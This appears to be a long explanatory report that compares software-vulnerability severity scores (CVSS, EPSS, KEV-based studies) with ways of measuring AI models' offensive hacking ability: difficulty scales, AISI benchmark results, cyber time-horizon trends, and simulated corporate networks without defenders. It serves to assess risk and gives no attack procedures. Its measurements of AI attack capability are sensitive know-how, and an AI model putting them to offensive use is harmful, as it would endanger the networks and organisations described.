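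Scorers often disagree about vulnerabilities outside curl too. Zhang, Massacci and Zhang (2026), in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities*, compared scores for about 44,000 vulnerabilities that both the National Vulnerability Database (NVD) and the registering organization had rated under version 3.1. The two scores differed for 61% of them. This probably overstates how often they disagree, because NVD left roughly 28,000 other scores alone and may have agreed with many of them. If it agreed with all of them, the share would fall to about 37%.

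Some of these differences are legitimate. A company that distributes Linux may switch on a protection that makes a flaw harder to exploit, and can reasonably give the flaw a lower score. NVD analysts told the researchers that they may assume the worst case when a flaw's description leaves out important details.

Zhang and colleagues also checked whether organizations rated similar vulnerabilities consistently. They grouped Microsoft vulnerabilities that shared the same description, type of flaw and affected product. Microsoft had given different ratings within 75 of 159 groups, and NVD had done so within 62 of the same groups. Microsoft's analysts may have known of real differences that a standard description left out, but a reader could not tell from the public record whether they had.

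NIST added details to nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, and still could not clear its backlog. In April 2026 it decided to stop routinely scoring CVEs that their submitters had already scored. This saves work but removes the easiest way to notice a doubtful score, which is to compare it with a second one. Users can still email NIST to request a separate score.

When fewer flaws get a second score, agreement can also look better than it is. Among organizations whose flaws NVD had also scored, 73% typically differed from NVD on at least one metric. When Zhang and colleagues counted every missing NVD score as agreement, the figure fell to 48%, although no scores had changed. The researchers did find a real improvement in agreement since 2025.

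### A new version changes the score

A flaw's score can also change because FIRST has changed the system. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues, 2026) compared the version 2 and version 3 scores of 113 flaws from a reconstruction of the Ukrainian power grid network that hackers attacked in 2015. The average score was 6.37 under version 2 and 7.55 under version 3. Averages of ordinal scores need caution, but the median also rose, from 5.8 (Medium) to 7.5 (High). The two scores for a flaw differed by 1.52 points on average and by 5.7 at most.

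The order of the flaws changed much less. The correlation between the two versions' rankings was 0.86 for exploitability and 0.82 for impact, where 1 means an identical order. A security team that fixes the highest-scoring flaws first might therefore notice little difference after switching versions, but a team contracted to fix everything that scores 7.0 or more could have far more to do.

Hellsten and colleagues highlight an even larger change in the exploitability sub-score, whose average fell from 8.26 to 2.89. Most of that drop occurs because the sub-score's maximum is 10 in version 2 but only 3.9 in version 3.

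### Agreement on the difficulty of AI tasks

SOLVE scores for hacking challenges also depend on human judgement, and Irregular acknowledges that experts may score the same challenge differently. It adds that scorers generally judge how complicated a flaw is by comparing it with others. Two scorers who have worked on different challenges may therefore disagree about what counts as a 5.

Irregular tested SOLVE on 16 challenges from a 2023 competition. The scores accounted for about 83% of the variation in how many teams solved each challenge and 72% of the variation in first solve time, both measured on logarithmic scales. This is good early evidence that the scores reflect difficulty for people. The test does not show whether a second scorer would have rated the 16 challenges the same way.

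Irregular has tried to make scoring more consistent in SOLVE+, its scale for multi-step attacks. Scorers answer narrower questions, use tables that describe what each score means, and have a colleague review their work before anyone uses the test. The tables should help, but they leave room for interpretation. In the table for the breadth of a reconnaissance task, one difference between a 5 and a 6 is that some sources of information are "non-obvious", and a source that is obvious to a specialist may not be obvious to a generalist. Peer review gives weaker evidence of agreement than independent scoring, because the first score may influence the reviewer.

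No one appears to have published a figure for how closely scorers agree on SOLVE, SOLVE+ or AISI's four difficulty levels. That gap is no reason to trust these scales more than CVSS, whose inconsistency is well known because researchers measured it. Measuring agreement on AI tasks would take fairly little work. Two experts could each score 30 challenges without seeing the other's answers, and the evaluator could publish both sets.

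### The same model in different tests

Evaluators get different results mainly because they give the model different tools, instructions, numbers of attempts or token limits. They seldom disagree about whether a model solved a hacking challenge. AISI's study with Irregular showed that a higher token limit alone can raise a model's success rate, so a rate published without its limit is as hard to interpret as a CVSS score without its version.

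Comparisons between models can be more stable than the scores. In its July 2026 comparison of open-weight and closed models, AISI allowed five attempts at each short task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt. When it raised the limit to 50 million tokens and used its full set of 96 tasks instead of 70, it still matched the open-weight models with the same closed models.

The comparison did change when AISI had the models attack a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert 20 hours. Each model could use up to 100 million tokens per run. GLM-5.2 had matched closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks, but on the network it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. Another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, had matched Opus 4.5 on the short tasks but did worse on the network than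 Claude Sonnet 4.5, a less capable model. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has few such networks. It also cannot tell whether a model that gets stuck lacks hacking skill or the ability to follow a long plan.

Even a rule that gives every model the same budget could mean equal tokens or equal spending. A run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could buy about 185 million tokens from GLM-5.2 or 7 billion from DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI set equal token limits, which suits a comparison of the models' abilities. Equal spending would be more relevant to an attacker with limited money, and might favor the cheaper models. AISI says its tests probably underestimate the open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to maximize their performance.

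### Scoring one's own product

Software suppliers often score the flaws in their own products, and AI developers test their own models. Both know their products better than outsiders do, but both can also benefit from a particular result. A supplier may want a low score to avoid alarming its customers. An AI developer may want a low score to keep a model below a capability threshold, or a high one to impress buyers in the security industry.

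The CVE records show little sign that vendors greatly underrate the flaws they publish, although the records cannot show which flaws vendors kept quiet about. Zhang and colleagues write that when vendors disagree with NVD, they tend to score about 1.2 points higher. But in their statistical table, the 1.2 points appear to be the difference between vendors and other registering organizations, which start about 1.5 points below NVD in the same model. Adding the two figures puts vendors close to NVD, or slightly below it.

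An AI developer's score is harder for outsiders to check than a software supplier's. Anyone with a copy of a program can examine a published flaw in it, but an outside evaluator needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased model. If the evaluator and the developer got different results, that would not prove bias, since the developer may have built better software around the model. AI developers also choose their own capability thresholds, whereas a software supplier has no say in where the Critical band begins.

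### Making disagreement visible

Publishing the answers behind a score lets readers find the cause of a disagreement. NVD and the security company Wordfence gave different severity levels to CVE-2023-7063, and their vector strings show that they disagreed about whether an attack requires user interaction. A security team can then settle that question for its own systems. AI evaluators can help readers in the same way by publishing the difficulty ratings for each skill and the results for each task.

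A score should also come with the name of the scorer and the version of the scale. The label "CVSS 9.1, added by CISA" would have shown curl's users that the rating did not come from the curl project. For an AI model, readers also need to know which tools it had, its token limit and the number of attempts.

Clear descriptions of each level help only if scorers use them. Wunder and colleagues suggest putting fuller guidance into the online CVSS calculator, which 77% of their participants used, because few people consult the separate documents. AI evaluation involves far fewer scorers, so an institute could have all of them practice on the same reference challenges and discuss the ones they rate differently.

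Rescoring a sample is enough to check how often scorers disagree. If NVD rescored a random 1,000 of the tens of thousands of vulnerabilities that suppliers score each year, it could estimate the overall rate of disagreement to within about three percentage points. Its analysts would have to do this without seeing the suppliers' scores.

Where scorers still disagree, they can publish a range. For the Chrome flaw, a range of 7.8 to 9.6 would reflect the disagreement better than any single number in the table. AISI already shows the lowest and highest results from its ten runs on the simulated network. That range reflects chance variation between runs, but not uncertainty about how hard the tasks are. To show that uncertainty too, an evaluator could recalculate a model's level with a second scorer's difficulty ratings and report both levels if they differ.

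## Bands, ties and ceilings

Severity scores lose information in three ways. Many flaws share a score, a cut-off can put two nearly equal flaws in different bands, and the scale stops at 10, so two flaws can both get the top score even when one is clearly worse. AI evaluations have the same problems. The ceiling became the most pressing one in 2026, because the best models began to solve nearly everything in some tests.

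### Why so many flaws share a score

CVSS version 3.1 has 2,592 possible vectors but a scale of only 101 scores, from 0.0 to 10.0. The 96 vectors with no impact all score 0, and the lowest score for any other vector is 1.6. *CVSS 9.8*, a blog post by the security company Root Evidence, adds that no vector produces 9.5 or 9.7. The 2,496 vectors with some impact therefore share at most 83 scores, an average of at least 30 vectors per score.

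Some ties follow from the numbers in the formula. An Adjacent attack vector, Low privileges and Required user interaction all have the value 0.62 when scope is unchanged, and the option easiest for the attacker in each of those metrics has the value 0.85. The 9.8 server flaw therefore drops to 8.8 if the attacker must be on the same local network, have an ordinary user account, or persuade someone to click a link. A company that lets thousands of customers open accounts would want to know which of the three conditions applied.

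The scores of real flaws are even more concentrated than the formula requires. *A Historical and Statistical Study of the Software Vulnerability Landscape* (Gueye and Mell, 2021) examined 55,441 version 3 scores from 2015 to 2019. Most flaws fell on a very small number of scores because the same few combinations of answers kept recurring. If every vector were equally common, the scores would form a rough bell shape with its peak a little above the middle. Only one vector produces a score of 9.8, yet Root Evidence estimates that about 7% of all scored CVEs have that vector.

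The ceiling hides differences that the formula calculates. If an attacker can easily exploit a flaw over the network, cross a security boundary, and cause total loss of confidentiality and integrity, the formula gives 10.4 before the ceiling is applied. A second flaw that also allows total loss of availability gets 10.7, but the ceiling reduces both scores to 10.0.

### The line between 8.9 and 9.0

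Flaws that score 7.0 and 8.9 are both rated High, while a flaw that scores 9.0 is Critical. Under CISA's 2019 directive, an agency had 30 days to repair a flaw that scored 8.9 and 15 days to repair one that scored 9.0.

The developers of SSVC (Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization), the word-based alternative to CVSS, object that CVSS scores are too imprecise for such a line. They claim that a score of 8.9 is 60% High and 40% Critical, which assumes that the "acceptable deviation" of 0.5 points is a margin of error. CERT/CC's *Representing Information for Decisions About Vulnerabilities* states the other assumption behind the percentages, that the errors follow a normal, bell-shaped distribution.

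The arithmetic is correct if 0.5 is the standard deviation of the errors. The boundary at 9.0 is then 0.2 standard deviations above 8.9, and 42% of a normal distribution lies beyond that point. But nearly a third of the errors would be larger than 0.5, which is hard to reconcile with calling 0.5 the margin of error. If 95% of errors were smaller than 0.5, the chance of a Critical rating would be about 35%.

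Both calculations still wrongly use the acceptable deviation as a margin of error. Mell and colleagues measured an acceptable deviation of 0.20 for the 66 most common vectors.

A score near the boundary can still be doubtful, because analysts disagree about the answers used to calculate it. Suppose 60% of analysts think an attack requires a click and score the flaw 8.8, while 40% think it does not and score it 9.8. Then 60% rate the flaw High and 40% rate it Critical. The scores fall at two points rather than along a bell curve, so moving the boundary from 9.0 to 9.2 would not change any of the ratings.

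CERT/CC's reasoning suits AI tests better, because evaluators can calculate the random error in a pass rate. Suppose a model must succeed in at least eight of ten independent attempts to be rated Hard. A model with a true success rate of 80% will miss that rating 32% of the time, while one with a true rate of 75% will get it 53% of the time. With 100 attempts and the same 80% threshold, the weaker model will get the rating only about 15% of the time, but the stronger model will still miss it more than 40% of the time because its true rate is exactly at the threshold. Readers therefore need the pass rate and the number of attempts as well as the band.

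### Choosing among thousands of 9.8s

Broad bands can leave a security team with too many flaws to fix first. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) divided the CVSS scale into ten equal parts and sorted 600 Microsoft flaws into them. The top three parts held more than half. A team could use the exact scores instead, but it would still have to choose among flaws with the same score.

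In *Ties at the Top*, Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026) tested how much those choices matter. They imagined a team that could examine only 5% of new CVEs and that chose them by either CVSS score or EPSS, the estimated probability of exploitation within 30 days. They then counted how many of the chosen flaws CISA later added to KEV, its catalog of exploited vulnerabilities.

The researchers studied CVEs published from March 17 to December 31, 2025, and in the first three months of 2026. They reconstructed each CVE's scores from 30 days after publication, so neither method used later information. After removing rejected CVEs and those already in the catalog, they checked which of the rest were added to it over the next 180 days.

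| | 2025 group | Early 2026 group |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible CVEs | 38,368 | 15,141 |
| CVEs selected by each method (5%) | 1,919 | 758 |
| Eligible CVEs later added to KEV | 40 | 11 |
| Of these, selected by CVSS | 5 | 4 |
| Possible range for CVSS, depending on how ties are broken | 3 to 9 | 1 to 5 |
| Of these, selected by EPSS | 16 | 3 |

In the 2025 group, only 241 flaws scored above 9.8. The remaining 1,678 places, 87% of the list, had to be filled from 3,743 flaws that scored exactly 9.8, and the CVSS score gave no basis for choosing among them. Martinuz and Ceravolo had decided in advance to break ties by earliest publication date, and then by lowest CVE identifier.

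Three of the flaws above 9.8 later entered the catalog, as did six in the tied group. The researchers' tie-breaking rule selected two of those six. Another rule could have selected anywhere from none to all of them, which gives the range of 3 to 9. EPSS selected 16 flaws that later entered the catalog, so its lead in 2025 did not depend on the tie-breaking rule.

In early 2026 the tie-breaking rule determined which method found more of the flaws that later entered the catalog. There were 589 places for the 1,434 flaws tied at 9.8, and they all went to the oldest flaws, those published by February 11. Four of the tied flaws later entered the catalog. Three were old enough to get a place, but the fourth was published on March 11. CVSS also found one flaw scored above 9.8, for a total of four, while EPSS found three. If the researchers had chosen randomly among the tied flaws, CVSS would have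 found 2.6 on average.

A larger team would have had the same difficulty, because in the 2025 group the cut-off fell among the flaws scored 9.8 whether the team could examine 1%, 5% or 10% of the total. Including every tied flaw would have doubled the 5% list to 3,984. With EPSS, at most 19 flaws were tied at any cut-off tested 30 days after publication. Martinuz and Ceravolo partly blame the small number of possible CVSS scores, but more decimal places would not separate the 9.8s, because they all have the same vector. To separate them, the team would need different information, such as which of its own systems have each flaw.

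The CVSS results also depended on who supplied the scores. Providers other than NVD supplied them for about 60% of the flaws in each group. When the researchers discarded those scores, the CVSS list included one of the 40 flaws in 2025 and none of the 11 in early 2026. A week after publication, CVE-2025-68613 had a score of 9.9 from another provider. By day 30, NVD had scored it 8.8, which took it off the CVSS list. Over the same period, its EPSS probability rose from 3.5% to 63.8%, and CISA added it to the catalog the following March.

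The 2025 result is good evidence for EPSS at this task, but 11 listings are too few to conclude much about early 2026. Together, the two methods missed more than half of the flaws that later entered the catalog. The catalog is also an incomplete record of attacks, and its dates show when CISA listed a flaw, not when attackers first used it.

The 30-day delay leaves out many of the most urgent cases. In the 2025 group, 92 flaws were in the catalog by day 30, more than twice as many as entered it in the next 180 days. Martinuz and Ceravolo repeated the comparison at day 7, and 60 flaws entered the catalog in the 180 days after that. Ranking by EPSS caught 23 of them. Ranking by CVSS caught 14, or 21 if ties were broken as favorably as possible.

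### When models solve the whole test

A test of AI models is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. AISI's hacking tests came close to saturation about a year after a model first completed one of the expert tasks. By May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had a perfect record on the six longest tasks. According to AISI, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched it on five, and on the sixth once AISI removed the limit of 2.5 million tokens.

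Models also got better at attacking the simulated networks that AISI had built as a harder test, and one eventually completed both. On the 32-step attack on a corporate network, GPT-4o, released in August 2024, completed an average of 1.7 steps with 10 million tokens, while Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed 9.8. By May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the whole attack in six of ten attempts, although with a higher token limit. It also completed the other network, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before.

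A perfect score gives only a lower bound on ability, because the test has no tasks hard enough to make the model fail. Two models with perfect scores could therefore differ greatly in ability. The formula from item response theory has the same limit. If a model never fails, a higher ability always fits its results better than a lower one, so the best estimate is infinite.

With few tasks, even the lower bound is uncertain. Suppose AISI's six longest tasks were a random sample from a larger set of such tasks. A model that could solve only 61% of the larger set would still have about a one in 20 chance of solving all six.

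Irregular allows for harder tests by letting SOLVE+ scores exceed 10. A scenario with two steps that each score 9.0 and a planning score of 10 would total 11.7. Irregular suggests that a scenario above 10 might require a team of world-class experts, and it knows of no existing evaluation that difficult. Evaluators still have to build such a scenario before they can show that a model can complete it.

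### Measuring ability in hours

The research non-profit METR measures ability on a scale with no fixed top. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. It doesn't measure how long the model works, which might be ten minutes on a task that takes a person two hours.

AISI uses the same approach for hacking tasks. For tasks on which it has not timed human experts, it relies on experts' estimates. It then runs each model on the tasks and fits a curve to the results. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) describes METR's version, a logistic curve that relates success to the base-2 logarithm of human time. One common way to write such a curve is:

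Probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(*k* × (log₂ *t* − log₂ *h*)))

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon and *k* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is the earlier formula for ability and difficulty, with the logarithm of human time replacing the difficulty rating. *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* calls this substitution METR's key insight.

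If a model has a 50% horizon of one hour and *k* is 0.69, the curve predicts that it will succeed on 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is therefore 15 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon. AISI focuses on the 80% horizon, so its figures are lower than METR's would be for the same model and tasks.

Time is measured on a ratio scale, so four hours is twice as long as two. Difficulty may not work the same way. Checking 200 computers for the same weak password might take a person ten hours, yet a novice could do it. The same novice might be unable to solve a one-hour cryptography puzzle, however long they had. When a model's horizon doubles, it can complete tasks that take people twice as long, but those tasks are not necessarily twice as hard.

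The curve also can't show how a model's chance of failure changes during a task. Toby Ord, a philosopher, proposed in 2025 that models fail at a constant rate for each minute a task would take a human. A model that completed half of one-hour tasks would then complete a quarter of two-hour tasks. Later analyses suggested that the failure rate falls as a task goes on.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* objects that differences between tasks can produce the same pattern. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of failing in each hour of cryptography work and never fails at web hacking. On an equal mix of the two, it would fail 25% of attempts in the first hour but only 17% of the remaining attempts in the second, because more of those would be web hacking. Its hourly failure rate on each type of task would be unchanged. Evaluators would have to run the model repeatedly on the same tasks to tell these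 explanations apart.

### How fast cyber time horizons are growing

Three groups have estimated how long the cyber time horizon of the best models takes to double. *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) reports a June 2025 estimate based on five benchmarks, with one attempt at each task. The best models then had a 50% horizon of six minutes. A later study by the AI safety firm Lyptus Research involved ten professional security experts. It put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex at about three hours, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

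| Estimate | Success rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Peters, June 2025 | 50% | About 5 months |
| AISI, November 2025 | 50% and 80% | 8 months |
| AISI, February 2026 | 80% | 4.7 months since late 2024 |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | 50% | 5.7 months since 2024; 9.8 months since 2019 |

A doubling time of 8 months means that horizons grow almost threefold in a year, while 4.7 months means almost sixfold. AISI's estimate changed by that much in three months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted. In May 2026, AISI could not tell whether their results were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

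Removing any single model from the February calculation changes the doubling time only slightly, to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI calculated a similar figure, 4.2 months, from METR's results for software tasks since late 2024. These results are fairly strong evidence of rapid growth, though the studies use similar methods and could share errors.

One weakness is that only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and in May the longest took 12. When a model solves nearly all of them, the evaluator can't see where its success would begin to fall. The time scale has no maximum, but the tasks limit how much of it the evaluator can measure. METR's method has the same limit. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of the software business, follows a METR rule by excluding models with 50% horizons above 16 hours when it fits the trend.

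The human times are also uncertain, especially for long tasks, where AISI has few measurements. AISI first estimated that an expert would need 14 hours for the 32-step network attack, and later raised that to roughly 20. It doesn't use that attack to calculate time horizons, but estimates for other long tasks could be just as far off. If all the human times were 30% too high, every horizon would be too high by the same proportion, and the doubling time would not change. If only the times for long tasks were too high, recent progress would look faster than it was.

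Token limits have an even larger effect. Longer tasks generally require more tokens, so a fixed limit cuts off attempts at the longest tasks first. AISI kept its limit at 2.5 million tokens partly because the best models succeed so often without the cap that AISI cannot calculate their horizons.

In a later analysis, AISI found that raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the 80% horizon of the best models from roughly 2 hours to 14. The higher figure is longer than any task in the suite in May, so it may depend on extrapolation. For models released over the previous year, the trend was also about 60% steeper at the higher limit, enough to shorten a doubling time of eight months to five. AISI recommends publishing a model's results at a range of token limits so readers can see whether its performance was still rising when the test stopped.

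## Whether scores predict real attacks

A score has predictive validity if it forecasts the outcome people use it to predict. A university entrance exam has it, for example, if students with higher marks do better in their courses. Security teams that start by patching the highest-scoring flaws assume that attackers prefer those flaws, and researchers have been checking that assumption against records of attacks for more than a decade. They have done much less of this checking for AI hacking tests, partly because it isn't obvious which outcome those tests should forecast.

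### Why most repairs fix flaws that nobody attacks

The security company VulnCheck found the first evidence of exploitation for 495 flaws in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4% of the number of CVEs published in those six months (Garrity, 2026, *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*). This percentage is a base rate, which is how common an outcome is before anyone looks at a score. It is approximate because some of the 495 flaws date from earlier periods. VulnCheck's *2026 Exploit Intelligence Report* (2026) follows a single year's flaws instead, and finds that attackers had exploited 1% of the CVEs numbered 2025 by the end of that year.

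Suppose attackers exploit 1.4% of all flaws, and a team patches 1,000 flaws rated High or Critical, the two bands that held 44% of the CVEs SQ Magazine counted in April 2026. The number of patches that fix an exploited flaw then depends on how many of the exploited flaws fall in those two bands.

| Share of exploited flaws that are High or Critical | Exploited flaws among the 1,000 | Flaws patched for each exploited one |
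|---|---|---|
| 44% (the score says nothing about attacks) | 14 | 71 |
| 80% | 25 | 40 |
| 100% | 32 | 32 |

Even in the last row, 31 of every 32 repairs fix a flaw that nobody attacks. The bands are too broad to improve on this. They contain 44% of all flaws, so even if they included every exploited flaw, the rate of exploitation within them would be only 2.3 times the base rate. The example also counts a flaw as exploited if attackers used it anywhere in the world, so the chance that they would use it against this particular team is even lower.

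A falling base rate makes the same score less useful. VulnCheck's ratio of exploited to disclosed flaws was 2.7% in the second half of 2023, when a team choosing at random would have patched 37 flaws for each exploited one. That number has since risen to 71 because disclosures grew much faster than attacks. In the first half of 2026, new CVEs rose 45% from the previous six months, while newly exploited flaws rose 10%. *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* (Loupia, 2026) reports VulnCheck's view that researchers found most of this year's flaws with the help of AI.

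The base rate also depends on whose count is used. VulnCheck added 884 flaws to its list of exploited vulnerabilities in 2025. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google's researchers counted 127 for the same year, although they seem to have included only flaws that were also disclosed that year. VulnCheck runs vulnerable machines as decoys, and in the first half of 2026 it saw attackers use 61 of the newly exploited flaws against them. Only 12 of those 61 were in CISA's KEV catalog, so a study that relied on the catalog would have counted the other 49 as unexploited.

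### Comparing attacked flaws with similar ones

*Comparing vulnerability severity and exploits using case-control studies* (Allodi and Massacci, 2014) is the best-known early test of CVSS against real attacks. It uses the method that medical researchers used in the 1950s to link smoking to lung cancer. In a case-control study, researchers start with people who have a disease, find similar people without it, and compare how many in each group smoked. Allodi and Massacci treated exploited flaws as the patients and a high CVSS score as the equivalent of smoking.

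An earlier version, *My Software has a Vulnerability, should I Worry?* (Allodi and Massacci, 2013), gives the underlying counts. The researchers took 49,599 flaws from the National Vulnerability Database and 1,277 that the security company Symantec had seen in viruses and network attacks. They grouped CVSS version 2 scores into their own bands. The last column of the table follows from their counts.

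| CVSS score | All flaws | Exploited flaws | Share exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 or more | 7,026 | 612 | 8.7% |
| Between 6 and 9 | 20,858 | 393 | 1.9% |
| Below 6 | 21,715 | 272 | 1.3% |
| Total | 49,599 | 1,277 | 2.6% |

A team that patched flaws at random would have found an exploited one 2.6% of the time, compared with 8.7% for a team that patched only flaws scoring 9 or more. On these figures, CVSS clearly beats chance. But Symantec mostly sees attacks on popular software, and the flaws in popular software may differ from other flaws in ways that also affect their scores. The raw counts can't show whether high-scoring flaws are attacked more often or are just more common in the software where Symantec sees attacks.

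Allodi and Massacci therefore drew 400 random samples of flaws whose impact ratings matched those of the exploited flaws. In a typical sample, attackers had exploited 5.0% of the flaws in the top two bands and 1.4% of those in the lowest band. They called the difference of about 3.5 percentage points a negligible reduction in risk. When they also matched the flaws by the software affected, the difference became −3.1 points, and the margin of error included zero. They concluded in their 2014 paper that fixing a flaw just because it has a high CVSS score is no better than picking flaws at random.

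That conclusion is harsher than the 2013 numbers justify. Nearly all the flaws had similar exploitability ratings, so most of the variation in their scores came from impact. Matching the samples on impact therefore removed much of the information in the CVSS scores before the test began. Exploitation was also rare, so the difference in percentage points had to be small. With about 52 exploited flaws in a typical sample and 960 flaws in the top two bands, even a perfect result would have given a difference of only 5.4 points.

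The researchers are still right that a patching policy requiring companies to fix every flaw in the top two bands will mostly have them fixing flaws that attackers ignore. In the matched samples, 95% of the flaws in those bands were not in Symantec's records of attacks.

Evidence about attackers' behavior was far more useful. Among flaws with publicly available exploit code, those with medium or high scores were 10.5 percentage points more likely to be exploited than those with low scores. Among flaws in exploit kits, which criminals buy to attack visitors to a website, the difference was 62 percentage points, although only ten flaws in that group had low scores. Appearing in a kit was itself a strong warning, since Symantec had recorded attacks on about three-quarters of those flaws. The data covered attacks on the general public, so the results may not apply to spies who pick a single target.

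Sophos News' *What's the best approach to patching vulnerabilities?* (2019) reports a later study with an apparently opposite result. The researchers collected 4,183 flaws that attackers had used between 2009 and 2018, and found that these tended to have high CVSS scores. Both findings can be true. In the 2013 data, 79% of exploited flaws scored above 6, but only 3.6% of the flaws scoring above 6 were exploited. The first figure matters to someone who wants to miss as few attacks as possible, and the second to someone who has to pay for the repairs.

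More recent data also suggest that CVSS does somewhat better than chance. In the 2025 comparison by Martinuz and Ceravolo, CVSS selected five of the 40 flaws that later entered CISA's catalog, while a random 5% of flaws would have included about two.

### When scoring systems disagree

Scoring systems that predict attacks well should mostly rank the same flaws highly. Koscinski and colleagues compared CVSS, EPSS, SSVC and the Exploitability Index on 600 Microsoft flaws disclosed between April and July 2024. The Exploitability Index is a machine-learning model that uses a flaw's description and how often attackers have exploited the same product. Only five flaws appeared in the top 100 of all four systems.

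The agreement is even weaker than it appears, because the researchers kept all the flaws tied at each cut-off, which made some lists much longer than 100. The CVSS list had at least 198 flaws, and one version of the SSVC list had at least 279. Four unrelated lists of roughly those lengths would share two or three flaws by chance.

Koscinski and colleagues describe this as a crisis of consistency, but they also explain that the systems serve different purposes. CVSS rates how dangerous a flaw is, EPSS estimates how likely attackers are to use it soon, and SSVC helps an organization decide what to do about it. A flaw could easily be dangerous, unlikely to be attacked soon and safe to leave until next month, so disagreement between the systems doesn't show that any of them is wrong.

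Some of the paper's statistics also exaggerate the conflict. The researchers divided the CVSS and EPSS scales into ten equal parts and measured how often a flaw landed in the same part of both. An EPSS probability of 10% is high for a typical flaw, while a CVSS score of 1.0 is about as low as scores get, so there is no reason to expect the parts to match. Comparing how the two systems rank the flaws is fairer, and those rankings were weakly to moderately correlated.

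Disagreement does matter when people use two systems for the same purpose. If a team uses either CVSS or EPSS to guess which flaws attackers will exploit next, it can compare both with what attackers later do. Thirteen of the 600 Microsoft flaws were in CISA's catalog. Twelve of them had CVSS scores of at least 7.0, but so did more than half of all 600 flaws. Nine of the 13 had EPSS probabilities below 10%, but the researchers took all the EPSS estimates from a single day. Thirteen exploited flaws are also too few to show much about which system predicts better.

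### What an AI capability score should predict

An obvious way to check a software flaw's severity score is to see whether attackers exploited the flaw, even if the records are incomplete. It is less clear what to check an AI capability score against, because the score could be a forecast of several different things.

| Possible outcome | How to check it | What affects it besides the model's skill |
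|---|---|---|
| Success on new hacking tests | Run the model on tasks it has not seen | Scaffold and token limit |
| Success against real systems | Authorized attacks on working networks | Defenders and security software |
| Help to human attackers | Compare people working with and without the model | The people's own skills |
| More or costlier attacks | Records of incidents and losses | Access, motives, defenses and rival models |

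A score may predict outcomes near the top of the table well and those near the bottom poorly, because outcomes further down depend more on things the test leaves out. Evaluators can already check the first outcome. AISI's short tasks roughly predicted how models would do on its simulated network, but they overestimated how well the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro would do.

Checking scores against real attacks is harder because people act on the scores. If a developer gives a dangerous model only to trusted defenders and no attacks follow, its high score may still have been right. Similarly, when companies rush to patch a flaw because its CVSS score is 9.8, criminals have fewer targets and less reason to attack it, so the score looks like a worse predictor than it would have if everyone had ignored it.

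Irregular's check of SOLVE is the most detailed one published for a difficulty scale for AI tests, but it does not directly address any of these outcomes. Irregular scored 16 challenges from DownUnderCTF 2023, a competition run by Australian university societies in which 1,424 teams solved at least one challenge. It then measured how well the SOLVE scores fitted three signs of difficulty.

| What SOLVE scores were compared with | R² |
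|---|---|
| Difficulty stated by the challenge's author, from Beginner (1) to Hard (4) | 0.79 |
| Number of teams that solved the challenge (log scale) | 0.83 |
| Time until the first team solved it (log scale) | 0.72 |

R² is the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line relationship with another accounts for. A value of 1 means every point lies on the line. For comparison, the number of teams solving a challenge and the first solve time had an R² of 0.88. Irregular doesn't expect any difficulty score to beat that, because both measures are results from the same competition.

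These values are high but very uncertain, because they come from only 16 challenges. If the challenges were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.83 would run from about 0.57 to 0.94. But Irregular chose challenges that covered a wide range of difficulty, which tends to raise R². A few challenges also scored much higher or lower than the teams' results suggested. Irregular describes SOLVE as comparable to the authors' own labels, so its main advantage may be that it shows where the difficulty lies.

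Irregular's check shows that a human newcomer would probably struggle with a challenge that SOLVE rates Hard. It doesn't show that an AI model would struggle too, and it doesn't measure harm. A contest puzzle could be extremely difficult but unlike anything criminals do, while an easy task such as trying stolen passwords on many accounts could be very useful to them.

### Practice networks with nobody defending them

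A cyber range is a simulated computer network built for practicing or testing attacks. Ranges come closer to a real operation than single puzzles do, because the attacker has to use what it learns on one machine to reach the next. AISI arranges the weaknesses in its ranges into a chain, starting where an intruder first gets access to the network. One of these ranges, "The Last Ones", is the 32-step corporate network that Claude Mythos Preview completed in six of ten attempts.

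Open-weight models were well behind when AISI published its comparison in July. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then got stuck.

AISI notes that its ranges have no active defenders, no defensive tools and no penalty for setting off alarms. A model can therefore try hundreds of passwords or scan every machine at once. A company with a good security team might notice this and disconnect the model within minutes. The test doesn't show whether the model could work more quietly if it had to.

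Even a small chance of detection at each step adds up over a long attack. Suppose defenders have a 3% chance of noticing and removing the intruder at each of the 32 steps. A model that completes the attack on the undefended network in 60% of its attempts would succeed only 23% of the time. If the chance were 10% per step, the model would succeed 2% of the time. These figures assume that the model never changes its behavior to avoid detection and that it cannot get back in after defenders remove it.

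The missing defenders matter less for predicting attacks on small organizations. Many clinics, schools and shops have nobody watching their networks at night, so an undefended range may be a fair model of them in that respect. A range result also leaves out how the attacker gets in. A real intruder has to trick an employee or break through the company's gateway before attempting any of the steps the range tests.

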